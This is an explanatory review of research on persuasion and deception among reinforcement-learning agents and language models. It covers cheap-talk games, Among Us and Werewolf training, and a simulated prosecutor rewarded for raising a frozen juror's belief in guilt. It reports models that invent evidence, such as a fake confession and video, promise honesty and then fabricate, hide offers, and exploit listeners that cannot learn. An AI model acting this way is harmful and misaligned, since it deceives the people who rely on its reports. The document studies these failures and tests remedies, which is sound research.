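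They prove that when the speaker is biased, no outcome is stable, including all of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, the speaker typically used one message for all the states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it came close to giving every state its own message, but in each state it could gain by sending the message for the next state up. The listener then reinterpreted the messages, the speaker exaggerated again, and the cycle continued. Both players always earned more than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's theory.

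In simulations, RL agents with partly conflicting rewards communicate more than the Crawford–Sobel bound allows, because the bound applies to agents in equilibrium and these agents never reach one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the bound as a hard limit on what such agents can communicate. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learn and a good deal of information also gets through. In Calvano and colleagues' own model, constant exaggeration does little damage because the listener corrects for it at once. A slower listener would be misled until it caught up.

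They also find that exaggeration can arise without any conflict of interest. Because the speaker sometimes experiments, any message might be random, so a sensible listener shifts its response towards the average. The speaker then gets more reward by overstating to offset the listener's caution. With no bias and their baseline settings, the stable outcomes still achieve at least 98% of the possible benefit, but too much experimentation rules out full honesty.

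### When the listener exploits the speaker

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated their experiment with a speaker that sent a number instead of a symbol. The number was drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance the speaker had learned. At every level of conflict, these agents communicated better than the ones that used symbols, as measured by total loss.

The individual losses, however, were uneven. At biases of 120° and 150°, the listener came close to hitting its own target every time, while the speaker's loss was close to b. The speaker would have lost only 90° by sending noise. The listener was therefore extracting information that the speaker would have been better off hiding, which is the reverse of the worry about persuasive AI systems.

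Researchers who study signalling call this manipulation, in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier. Biologists who study animal signals call an exchange communication if it benefits both sides, and manipulation if either side gains at the other's expense. In this sense, agents in the circular game could be manipulated without holding a false belief or suffering a lapse of judgement. Conversely, the guide who overstates the value of a spotted mushroom counts as communicating if the tourist ends up with a better mushroom.

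The listener's dominance depended on a technical detail. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the speaker learn the logarithm of the variance rather than the variance, the two agents' losses became much more even, and both agents did much better at high levels of conflict. They concluded that the original speaker had probably been hard to train. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that listeners generally have an advantage, but it does show that one agent can be losing even when the rate of information transfer is high.

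Their remedy is to require that both agents benefit. They compare each agent's loss with 90°, its loss without communication, and with b, its loss when the other agent gets its way completely. They also propose choosing among training settings by the sum of the squared losses, which penalises an uneven split. At b = 60°, losses of 30° and 30° have the same total as losses of 0° and 60°, but the squares sum to 1,800 for the even split and 3,600 for the uneven one.

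Exploitation can still score better than no communication on the squared measure. At b = 120°, a listener that fully exploits the speaker produces 0² + 120² = 14,400, which is lower than the 90² + 90² = 16,200 of two agents that don't communicate, though the speaker is worse off. Full exploitation scores worse than no communication only above about 127°. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and say that one must still check whether each side gained.

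### The negotiator that hid its offers

Their second game, taken from earlier work by Cao and colleagues, tests what happens when one agent has nothing to gain from talking. Two agents divide a pool of three kinds of item, and each places its own private value on each kind. They take turns proposing a split, and get nothing if they run out of turns without agreeing.

In Noukhovitch and colleagues' version, the first agent to move took nearly everything when neither could see the other's proposals. When proposals were visible, the split was almost even. When the agents could send free-form messages but proposals were hidden, the first mover still took nearly everything. Cao and colleagues had reported a fair split in that condition, but Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after working with the original team.

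To test whether the agents simply found it too hard to invent a language, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the free-form messages with a mask, so an agent only had to choose whether to show or hide its proposal for each of the three kinds of item. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the first learned to hide everything, which preserved the conditions under which it was winning.

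Noukhovitch and colleagues then removed the first agent's advantage. Under a new rule, the game ended only when an agent repeated the other's last proposal, which was hard to do without communicating. Both agents did badly without messages. When they could send messages, they learned to communicate and both earned more, though the learning was somewhat chaotic and they missed much of the possible reward. A test that looked only for false messages would not have flagged the first agent in the original game, because it won by not communicating.

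### Measuring and rewarding influence

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does. Positive listening means that the messages affect what another agent does. They trained agents on simple games and found some whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other player. To detect such cases, they propose artificially changing the message and measuring how much the listener's choice of action changes, which they call the causal influence of communication.

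Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar quantity into a reward. Their speaker earns more when its message m shifts the probabilities of the listener's action a. With s for what the listener sees for itself, the reward for influencing one listener is

D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the listener's probabilities given the message and its average probabilities over the messages the speaker might have sent. Over many rounds, this reward pushes up the mutual information between message and action, which is the amount that knowing one of them reveals about the other.

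Neither quantity includes the listener's payoff. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the influence reward applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone. In the prosecutor example, when the investigation reveals everything, the report and the judge's verdict share 0.88 bits of mutual information, and the judge gets every verdict right. Under the prosecutor's preferred rule, they share 0.97 bits, and the judge gets 70% of verdicts right. A speaker rewarded for influence would therefore favour the rule that is worse for the judge.

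Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others harmfully through its physical actions, but argue that a message must contain useful information to change the listener's behaviour, because the listener trains only on its own reward and can ignore any message that doesn't help. Their experiments fit this argument. In two games where agents gather apples and all benefit from cooperation, agents rewarded for influencing others through messages learned faster and collected more as a group for most of training. Individual agents also tended to receive more reward when messages influenced them.

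The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Jaques and colleagues draw. A listener that has learned what messages mean and can ignore them should do no worse by following them than by ignoring them, but it may do no better, like the judge under the prosecutor's rule. The games Jaques and colleagues use are also an easy test, because their structure already favours cooperation. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that where agents compete, someone who relies on influence measures may mistake manipulation for communication. Checking whether both sides gained would fix this.

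### Full reward without a shared meaning

Two agents may both get everything they want without understanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play a Lewis game with two states and two actions, in which each agent sometimes spoke and sometimes listened. Both earned 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and neither knew in advance which action suited which state. The speaker could not see what the listener did, and the listener could not see the state.

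All the pairs learned to succeed essentially every time, but in about 40% of 1,000 runs the two agents used the signals in opposite ways. One sent signal A when the state was red, and the other sent it when the state was green. Each had learned to respond correctly to the other's signals, so an agent that sent A to report red would react to A as if it meant green.

The misunderstanding became apparent when a third agent joined. The agents do not track who is speaking, so a newcomer who hears A from both partners must respond to both in the same way, and no single response suits both. After another 10,000 rounds, the groups still averaged 0.80 out of 1. The groups that recovered were those whose two original members already agreed on the meanings.

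Groups that started with three freely mixing agents almost always developed a shared code, and coped well when a fourth joined. But having more than two agents was not enough by itself. Opposite codes were common again when Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three agents apart during training, or split four agents into two groups and let each agent talk only to members of the other group.

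The players in this game have identical interests, so neither manipulates the other. But a speaker trained with a single listener may learn what works on that listener, and even a perfect score doesn't show whether its messages would mean the same to anyone else.

### Making it worthwhile to listen

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train speakers whose signals a self-interested listener would choose to follow. In one test, which resembles the prosecutor's case, a professor recommends students to an employer. One student in three is strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 for every hire.

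If the letters contain no useful information, the employer hires nobody, and both the professor and the employer get 0. If the professor writes honestly, both average 1/3 per student. The professor does best by praising every strong student and just under half of the weak ones. The employer still gains slightly by hiring everyone who gets praise. As the share of weak students praised approaches half, the professor's average approaches 2/3 and the employer's approaches 0.

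With ordinary policy-gradient training on both sides, the agents ended up with the useless letters. The professor's early messages were close to random, so the employer had no reason to pay attention, and once it had stopped paying attention the professor could not win it back alone. Lin and colleagues' solution is to add obedience constraints to the professor's training. For a message that recommends action a, the constraint is

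Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for every alternative a′,

where s is the state, P(s) its probability, φ(a | s) the chance that the speaker recommends a in that state, and r the listener's reward. In words, a listener who hears the recommendation must do at least as well on average by following it as by doing anything else. If the professor praises a fraction q of weak students, the condition for "hire" is 1/3 − (2/3)q ≥ 0, so q can be at most a half.

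With constraints of this kind, training made the professor credible but still led to the professor's favourite outcome. Training the professor entirely on the employer's reward produced honest letters instead. Lin and colleagues could also get more honest letters by requiring that the employer gain by some margin from following them. Raising the margin brought the letters closer to the truth until they were very honest, after which a larger margin made no further difference.

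The method can be hard to apply because its constraints require an estimate of what the listener gains from each action. That is easy to estimate in a game with known payoffs, but much harder for a real purchase. The original version also needs access to the listener's policy during training, or a good estimate of it.

In Lin and colleagues' other test, the listener moves around a grid looking for a green apple, while the speaker is rewarded when the listener reaches a red one. The speaker got more reward from steering the listener when the listener could see only its own position, or nothing at all, than when it could see both its position and the green apple.

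### Listeners that can stop listening

In several of these experiments, a listener that keeps learning from its own results can stop responding to messages that don't help it, so a speaker that pushes its own interests too far loses its influence. This happened to the professor under ordinary training, and to the speaker on the circle when the conflict was large. Ignoring messages can also hurt the listener. The employer who ignored every letter avoided all the weak students but also missed all the strong ones.

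The limit is tighter or looser depending on how the listener learns. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study a speaker that faces the same listener over many rounds without committing to a rule. They compare its average payoff with what it could get from a perfectly rational listener by committing to the best possible rule. In the prosecutor's case, that benchmark is a 60% conviction rate.

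Lin and Chen prove that a listener with no swap regret limits the speaker to roughly the committed optimum in the long run. No swap regret means that, for each action the listener took, no other action would have served it noticeably better across the rounds in which it took that action. The limit holds even if the speaker knows how the listener learns and keeps changing its strategy. So a judge who learns this well still convicts up to 60% of defendants. Lin and Chen also construct a case in which the speaker does significantly better than the committed optimum against a listener that simply does whatever has worked best on average. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) had earlier found the same for a learning listener.

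If a listener relies on past averages, a speaker can build up trust and then exploit it. Suppose a judge always finds out afterwards whether a defendant was guilty, and convicts flagged defendants as long as at least half of all those flagged so far were guilty. The prosecutor flags only the guilty among the first 1,000 defendants, which produces 300 correct convictions, and then starts flagging everyone. The judge convicts about 750 more people, 525 of them innocent, before the guilty share of all flagged defendants falls to half. The prosecutor's overall conviction rate is again 60%, but all the wrongful convictions come in the second period. A judge who counted only the last 100 flags would stop after about 70 convictions in that period.

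A judge who learned to trust the flag during the honest period and then stopped learning would convict everyone from then on. The prosecutor's success rate would rise to 100%, and 30% of the judge's verdicts would be right.

The circular game gives the same result for a frozen listener. If the listener has learned to hit its own target perfectly and can no longer change, the speaker only has to shift its code by b degrees to make the listener hit the speaker's target instead. This lowers the speaker's loss from b to 0 and raises the listener's from 0 to b. When b exceeds 90°, the listener would do better by guessing at random.

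Jaques and colleagues' argument that a listener is free to ignore useless messages therefore doesn't apply to a fixed reward model, or to a language model with frozen parameters that plays a juror. Such a listener may still be hard to fool, because it may have learned to discount certain claims or have evidence to check them against. But its defences don't change after its training stops, and the speaker can learn where they fail during the rest of its own training.

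People keep learning, but they can learn to distrust a speaker only if they find out how its advice turned out and then meet that speaker again, or hear from others who did. Lin and colleagues point out that a speaker can announce a fair rule and follow an exploitative one if listeners have no way to pass on its reputation. A customer who buys one water filter in ten years has to rely on reviews from earlier buyers.

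## Players in Among Us who invent evidence for a true accusation

Designers can protect listeners by rewarding the speaker only when a message moves them towards the right answer. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this for the online game Among Us in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their players learned to accuse the right person but often made up the evidence.

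In the text version of the game, four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. Each player sees only the room it is in. The crewmates have tasks to finish, and the imposter tries to kill them without being seen. When a player reports a body, everyone still alive speaks twice, in messages of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and the imposter wins once only one crewmate is left. The crewmates share a goal, but they don't know which player is the imposter.

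### Rewards for listening and speaking

Every player is a version of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A crewmate trained by reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks learns little about which messages helped, since its team can lose even after a good message. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals that use the imposter's real identity, which is available from the game software.

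Before the discussion and between messages, the software prompts each living crewmate to say whom it would vote for, and records the probability that the model gives each player. The listening loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the real imposter. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so reducing it trains crewmates to identify the imposter from what they have seen and heard.

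The speaking reward uses the same probabilities. Let B be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the real imposter. A crewmate's message earns

r = B after the message − B before it.

Suppose Green is the imposter, and the three living crewmates assign that probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. One of them says it saw Green leaving the room where the body was, and the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. B, the sum of these probabilities, has gone from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.7. The reward is the same whether the speaker really saw Green there or was on the other side of the map and invented the sighting. If Green were innocent, the same message would probably lower B and reduce the speaker's reward. The main difference from the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues is that theirs rewards moving a listener in any direction.

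Because the reward is a plain difference in probabilities, it also pays a crewmate to overstate a suspicion. Suppose only Green and Blue are suspects, and the speaker is 60% sure that it was Green. If the message leaves a listener with a probability b for Green, the speaker can expect that listener's probability for the real imposter to be

0.6b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.4 + 0.2b.

An honest "probably Green" that leaves the listener's belief b at 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.52, and an invented sighting that raises b to 0.95 gives 0.59. If the reward used the logarithm of the probability, as the listening loss does, the expected reward would be highest at b = 0.6. But the speaker could still use an invented detail to bring the listener to 0.6.

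Training listeners on the right answer doesn't necessarily teach them to reject invented evidence. They learn how often a given kind of message names the real imposter. If crewmates mostly invent sightings of players they already have good reason to suspect, a claimed sighting is a useful clue, and the listening loss trains crewmates to believe it. But they can no longer tell strong evidence from weak. Suppose real sightings point to the imposter 95% of the time and hunches 60% of the time, and the two are equally common. If speakers present both as sightings, a listener that has learned perfectly will assign each claimed sighting a 77.5% probability of naming the imposter.

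### What the crewmates learned to say

With both the listening loss and the speaking reward, the crewmates won about twice as often as with RL alone, and over three times as often as untrained models more than four times their size. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and adding the speaking reward raised the win rate only a little. That small gain may not be due to the speaking reward, because when Sarkar and colleagues added it, they also raised the weight of the listening loss from 0.1 to 3.0 to keep training stable. Crewmates trained without the speaking reward already shared their suspicions in coherent messages.

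The untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused. The fully trained crewmates often named the imposter and described what sounded like observations from the game, such as a player leaving the room with the body. But Sarkar and colleagues write that crewmates often "simply make up evidence" and say whatever will get the correct imposter ejected. They do not give a rate for this behaviour or compare crewmates trained with and without the speaking reward, so we cannot tell how much of the invention that reward caused.

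In one sample discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green places the body in room (1,0) and says that Red killed Blue. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says it believes Red is the imposter. The group correctly votes Red out. Green's claim is a fabrication, meaning a claim presented as fact that nothing available to the speaker supports, whether or not the speaker recognises this. It may not have decided the vote, since Yellow had already linked Red to the imposter in a garbled message.

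Green may have lost track of what happened. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether unsupported statements come from small models' poor recall or would persist in larger ones. The researchers also trained the models to predict their next observation of the game, in order to keep their language intact, and noticed that this helped the models' messages follow the patterns of real observations. This training could have contributed, because a model with that skill can produce a believable sighting whether or not it saw anything.

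Fabrication was rare in a study of models that had not been trained on the game. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 and had another model classify what they said. Of the utterances it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% stated something false. Neither kind reliably predicted who won. The contrast fits the idea that training on the game encourages invention, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and only this one counted fabrications.

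### When the conclusion is true and the evidence is not

A crewmate loses speaking reward for turning the others against an innocent player, but not for inventing evidence against the real imposter. The invented evidence gives the listeners a false belief but leads them to a better choice, as when the tour guide overstates the value of a spotted mushroom.

The rules of the game prevent most of the harm that invented evidence could do. There is only one imposter, so a correct ejection ends the game, and nobody has to act again on the false belief about who was in which room. In a longer investigation, an invented sighting of Green might also give a false alibi to whoever was supposedly with Green. The false evidence would then mislead the crewmates in later rounds, and a reward that covered those rounds could discourage it.

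Crewmates can also earn the reward without giving any evidence. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent during discussions. The imposter didn't know this convention, so it spoke and the crewmates voted for it. In other runs, the crewmates all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These tricks produced nearly perfect win rates at first, but they would fail against an imposter that knew the convention.

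To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate while the others trained. It had been trained to identify imposters using only the listening loss. It kept talking, so a team that voted out anyone who spoke would sometimes eject one of its own members. The frozen crewmate forces the others to communicate in a way an outsider can follow, but it doesn't make them truthful. Its belief also counts towards B, so the speakers are partly training against a listener that cannot learn to discount their inventions.

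Sarkar and colleagues also trained imposters, with the speaking reward reversed. An imposter that lowered B from 1.6 to 0.9 would earn 0.7. They copied the way crewmates talked and accused other players in return. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, and so sometimes helped the imposter. Even so, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% over repeated rounds in which each side trained against the other. If crewmates routinely invent sightings, an imposter's invented sighting is harder to recognise. Sarkar and colleagues did not test whether truthful crewmates would have resisted imposters better.

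Accusations also easily sway other language models. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 open-weight models on the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to find and vote out hidden wolves. Each model rated its suspicion of a player from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported how an accusation changed that rating. When the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was secretly on the wolves' side. The models could not see the accuser's role, so the similar shifts are not necessarily a mistake, but they do mean that a wolf who has earned trust can raise suspicion of a villager with a false accusation. Only the largest models, with at least 30 billion parameters, became slightly less suspicious of the accused when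 the accuser was a wolf they already distrusted.

### Separate rewards for reading and influencing

Sarkar and colleagues added their two signals because the crewmates learned too little about discussion from winning and losing. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had the same problem when they trained models on wins and losses alone in six games with hidden roles. Most showed no steady improvement. In Werewolf, average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

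He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success with the same kind of reward. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate stronger models' winning games, which raised its win rate on three games from 33% to 57%. RL on wins and losses then raised it to 81%. For each update they played every starting position eight times and compared the results, which makes it easier to see which choices mattered. The trained players tended to share information more openly and to check one another's claims against public evidence. A reward for winning can therefore encourage players to share and check evidence, at least when their side benefits from finding the truth.

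Zhang and colleagues instead gave separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them. For the reading reward, a player states whom it suspects, and the software compares this with the real roles. For the influence reward, the software records what the player wants the others to do and checks whether their later votes move that way. In Werewolf, a villager earns the influence reward when it moves other players towards voting out a wolf. Much like Sarkar and colleagues' reward, this ties the reward to a true conclusion but leaves the speaker free to choose the evidence.

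A player on the deceiving side earns the influence reward for leading others to a false conclusion. In One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained a player called the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. The Minion picked an innocent target and earned reward when others voted for that player and not for the werewolf. Training increased votes for the target in all five models, by 2.1% to 28.7%. In a test based on the game Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained player's message. Training raised the share of votes that went as intended by 10.6% to 21.3%.

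For complete games, they combined the two rewards with smaller ones for useful events such as voting out an opponent, and trained all the players on one side together. The villagers' win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to at least 95% with nine players. The trained nine-player team then beat wolves played by nine different models in 72% to 96% of games. But the trained model always controlled every villager, and the same arrangement led Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates to their convention of silence. These tests cannot rule out a similar convention, because the new wolves would not know it either. Sarkar and colleagues found that training one player at a time alongside frozen teammates carried over to new games better than training a whole team.

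Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the players' messages were true. Their reward for complete games subtracts points for badly formatted answers and for illegally revealing hidden information, but not for false statements. Their closest check was a blind rating of complete games, in which raters considered whether players' beliefs had support in the evidence and whether their public speech matched their private reasoning. The trained players' score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70 out of 5. A villager that sincerely suspects Green and invents a sighting of Green could still do well on such a rating, because the accusation matches the belief. The paper describes the raters as human, but one of its robustness checks excludes games in which the opponent came from "the evaluator model family", which suggests that a model supplied at least some of the ratings.

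Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether their players succeed through evidence, repetition, confidence or quirks of the listening models. They suggest that rewards for influence may need truthfulness as a constraint.

*The Stackelberg Speaker*, by a separate group (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), uses a reward that does not depend on the truth at all. Before a player speaks, a language model writes three replies that the player would like to hear from the next speaker and three that it would not. The reward is the total log-probability of the three welcome replies minus that of the three unwelcome ones, as estimated by a frozen language model that stands in for the next speaker. A villager who wrongly suspects another villager is rewarded as much for winning support as one who is right. In 50-game tests against untrained opponents, this training raised the villagers'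 win rate in Werewolf from 18% to 52% and the werewolves' from 80% to 88%. The messages also became longer, probably because the model was adding rhetorical detail to be more persuasive. In games with 16 human volunteers, adding the training to the strongest existing agent cut the votes it received from humans from 0.54 to 0.39 per game.

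## A simulated prosecutor trained to win convictions

Counting the invented sightings in Among Us would require comparing every message with what the player had seen. Fabrications are easier to identify in a trial with a written list of evidence, because any specific fact the prosecutor presents that isn't on the list is made up. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models as prosecutors in such trials and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident that the defendant was guilty.

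### The trial game

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records cover 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the trial reports into separate items of evidence for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these cases for training and kept 100 for testing. Both the prosecutor and the juror see a summary of the case, but only the prosecutor sees the numbered items of evidence. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror answers with a probability of guilt, its reasons and a verdict. The prosecutor reads that answer before writing the next argument.

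The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The juror was a larger model from the same developer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its parameters frozen. A neutral version of the juror started with a 0.5 probability of guilt. A stubborn version started at 0.1, with instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof. The prosecutor's reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f,

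where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is its probability after the third round, and r_f is a score for writing in the required format. A prosecutor that moves the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 plus the small format term. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty, or on whether the arguments matched the evidence.

The only requirement of accuracy was an instruction in the prosecutor's prompt to "be honest about what you present". The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that the evidence it revealed "is always true". In Bayesian persuasion, the judge can rely on the prosecutor's report because the law compels honesty. Here the juror relied on the report in the same way, but nothing compelled the prosecutor to be honest. As in cheap talk, the prosecutor could say whatever worked, but its listener believed that false reports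 were impossible and could not learn otherwise from experience.

### More conviction, more invention

Against the stubborn juror, 100 steps of training raised the average gain in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible gain was 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

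Wei and colleagues also had a language model check each dialogue for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they class as misaligned. After training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The largest increases were in false information (fabrication), misrepresentation (distorting an item on the list) and belief coercion (dictating the probability or verdict the juror should reach). The trained 4B model fabricated something in 73% of its games against the neutral juror and in nearly all against the stubborn one.

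A sample case suggests that a harder juror led to more invented evidence because the juror explained its doubts and the prosecutor made up evidence to remove them. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model opened mostly with real evidence, such as a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed in a room that Gutteridge unlocked. The juror moved from 0.1 to 0.45, and explained that it still had no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the next round, the prosecutor produced a confession, in a note supposedly in Gutteridge's handwriting, and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list, and video did not exist at the time.

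The fabrication carried over to conversations outside the training. Wei and colleagues tested the models in two dialogue games built by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more claims after their courtroom training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The house game is a fairly broad test, with 211 combinations of features such as a garage or a basement. The nutrition game is narrower, since all 28 of its versions draw on the same five facts.

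### Which strategies moved the juror

To see what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 dialogues in which the two models argued the 100 test cases before the stubborn juror. Some dialogues used the plain instructions, others used a prompt that listed all 42 strategies, and the rest used prompts that told the model to rely on a single named strategy.

A strategy can look effective merely because models tend to use it when the evidence is strong. The researchers therefore removed from each dialogue's final belief y an average effect α for its prompt and model and an average effect β for its case:

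ỹ = y − α − β.

They made the same adjustment to the record of whether each strategy appeared, then calculated the correlation between the two adjusted quantities. A positive correlation means that when the strategy appeared, the juror tended to end up surer of guilt than usual for that case and prompt.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical appeal and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point) also had positive correlations. A rise of 0.8 received the same reward whether it came from careful reasoning about the real evidence or from an invented confession.

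Training increased fabrication so much partly because the models already made about one fabricated claim per game at the start, which gave it examples to reinforce that a speaker that never exaggerates would not have provided. The limited supply of real evidence probably mattered too. An honest prosecutor can present the evidence better but cannot offer a juror a confession that does not exist, whereas a prosecutor that invents evidence can always supply another item.

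The correlations are weaker evidence of cause than the change during training, because a strategy may be a response to the juror's belief rather than its cause. In the third round of a forgery case, the trained 8B model announced that the probability of guilt was at least 98%, but the juror's belief in guilt had already reached 0.92. The auditor counts the announcement as belief coercion, and the final belief was high, but most of the rise came before the announcement. A cleaner test would replace an invented item with a real one in otherwise identical arguments and compare the juror's reactions.

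The list of misaligned strategies also doesn't match manipulation, if manipulation means distorting or bypassing someone's judgement. A prosecutor's claim that the evidence puts guilt above 90% counts as coercion, though many people would regard it as normal advocacy. The 31 strategies that Wei and colleagues accept include time pressure and priming, and they define priming as influence through small cues that often work unconsciously. The misaligned list also doesn't include leaving out evidence that helps the defendant. The number of fabricated claims is therefore a clearer sign of trouble than the number of misaligned strategies.

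### Deception or error

Sarkar and colleagues could not say whether their crewmates were making things up or losing track of what had happened. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. They call it deception when the prosecutor recognises that the evidence does not support a claim but presents it anyway, and hallucination when it presents such a claim without recognising this.

For each model, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They then asked the model at each of these stages whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw only the background and the evidence. In the other, it saw the dialogue up to just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the court record.

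The models often recognised the fabrications but also accepted some of them as true, so Wei and colleagues conclude that both explanations apply. The models made more errors during a trial than outside it. Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than claims invented early, but on the same claims, the models made more errors the longer they had trained.

Some of those errors may have causes other than a failure to recognise false claims. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would look the same as one that could no longer tell true from false. A model playing a prosecutor may also be lying to the judge when it calls its own claim true during the trial. Conversely, a model that rejects a claim when asked about it may not have considered whether the claim was true when writing it.

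The reasoning that the models write before each argument suggests something between the two explanations. In the forgery case, the 8B model reasoned that it needed irrefutable evidence, such as proof of how the forger worked or a witness to the forgery. It then gave evidence numbers to three items that did not exist, including a handwriting expert's testimony and a bank record. It had moved from describing evidence that would help to presenting that evidence as real, and it never mentions in the published reasoning that it made the items up.

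Wei and colleagues tested whether a prosecutor that could recognise fabrications would stop making them. They added a second training task in which the model had to classify statements as true or false in the middle of a trial. The examples were split equally among fabricated claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence in different words. The last two groups kept the model from relying on length or style. Accuracy at identifying fabrications became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game barely changed.

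The extra task changed how the model answered a question about truth, but an invented confession still received the same reward in the trial. If the model became better at recognising the truth, fabrications that had been hallucinations would become deceptions under the researchers' definitions.

### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the prosecutor a guidance prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before RL, they also trained some models on 614 demonstration dialogues in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. These were written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

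Guidance and demonstrations both reduced misaligned strategies at first, but the models quickly returned to those strategies once RL rewarded belief alone. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one case under the guidance prompt, the 4B model promised in its reasoning to make no false claims. In the argument that followed, it invented a date for a letter and said that someone had verified it against estate records that appear nowhere in the evidence.

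A penalty changed the reward itself:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3n,

where n is the number of different misaligned strategies that the auditor finds in the dialogue. Leaving aside the format term, a prosecutor that gains 0.8 with three flagged strategies scores 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. One that gains only 0.3 with none scores 0.3. Since no prosecutor can gain more than 0.9 from the stubborn juror, three flags cancel even a perfect result.

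Wei and colleagues report the following changes. The first three rows describe models before RL, and the last two describe models after 200 steps with the penalty.

| Remedy | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief gain, 4B | Belief gain, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | −6.2% | −13.8% | – | – |
| Guidance and the model's own clean dialogues | −19.2% | −27.2% | – | – |
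| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean dialogues | −45.1% | −16.4% | – | – |
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's dialogues and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked far better than guidance alone, and it worked best on models first trained on GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations. Those models had a balance between persuasion and misaligned strategies comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But they were a good deal less persuasive than the models trained without guidance or a penalty, for which RL had raised the belief gain by about 76% (4B model) and 132% (8B model).

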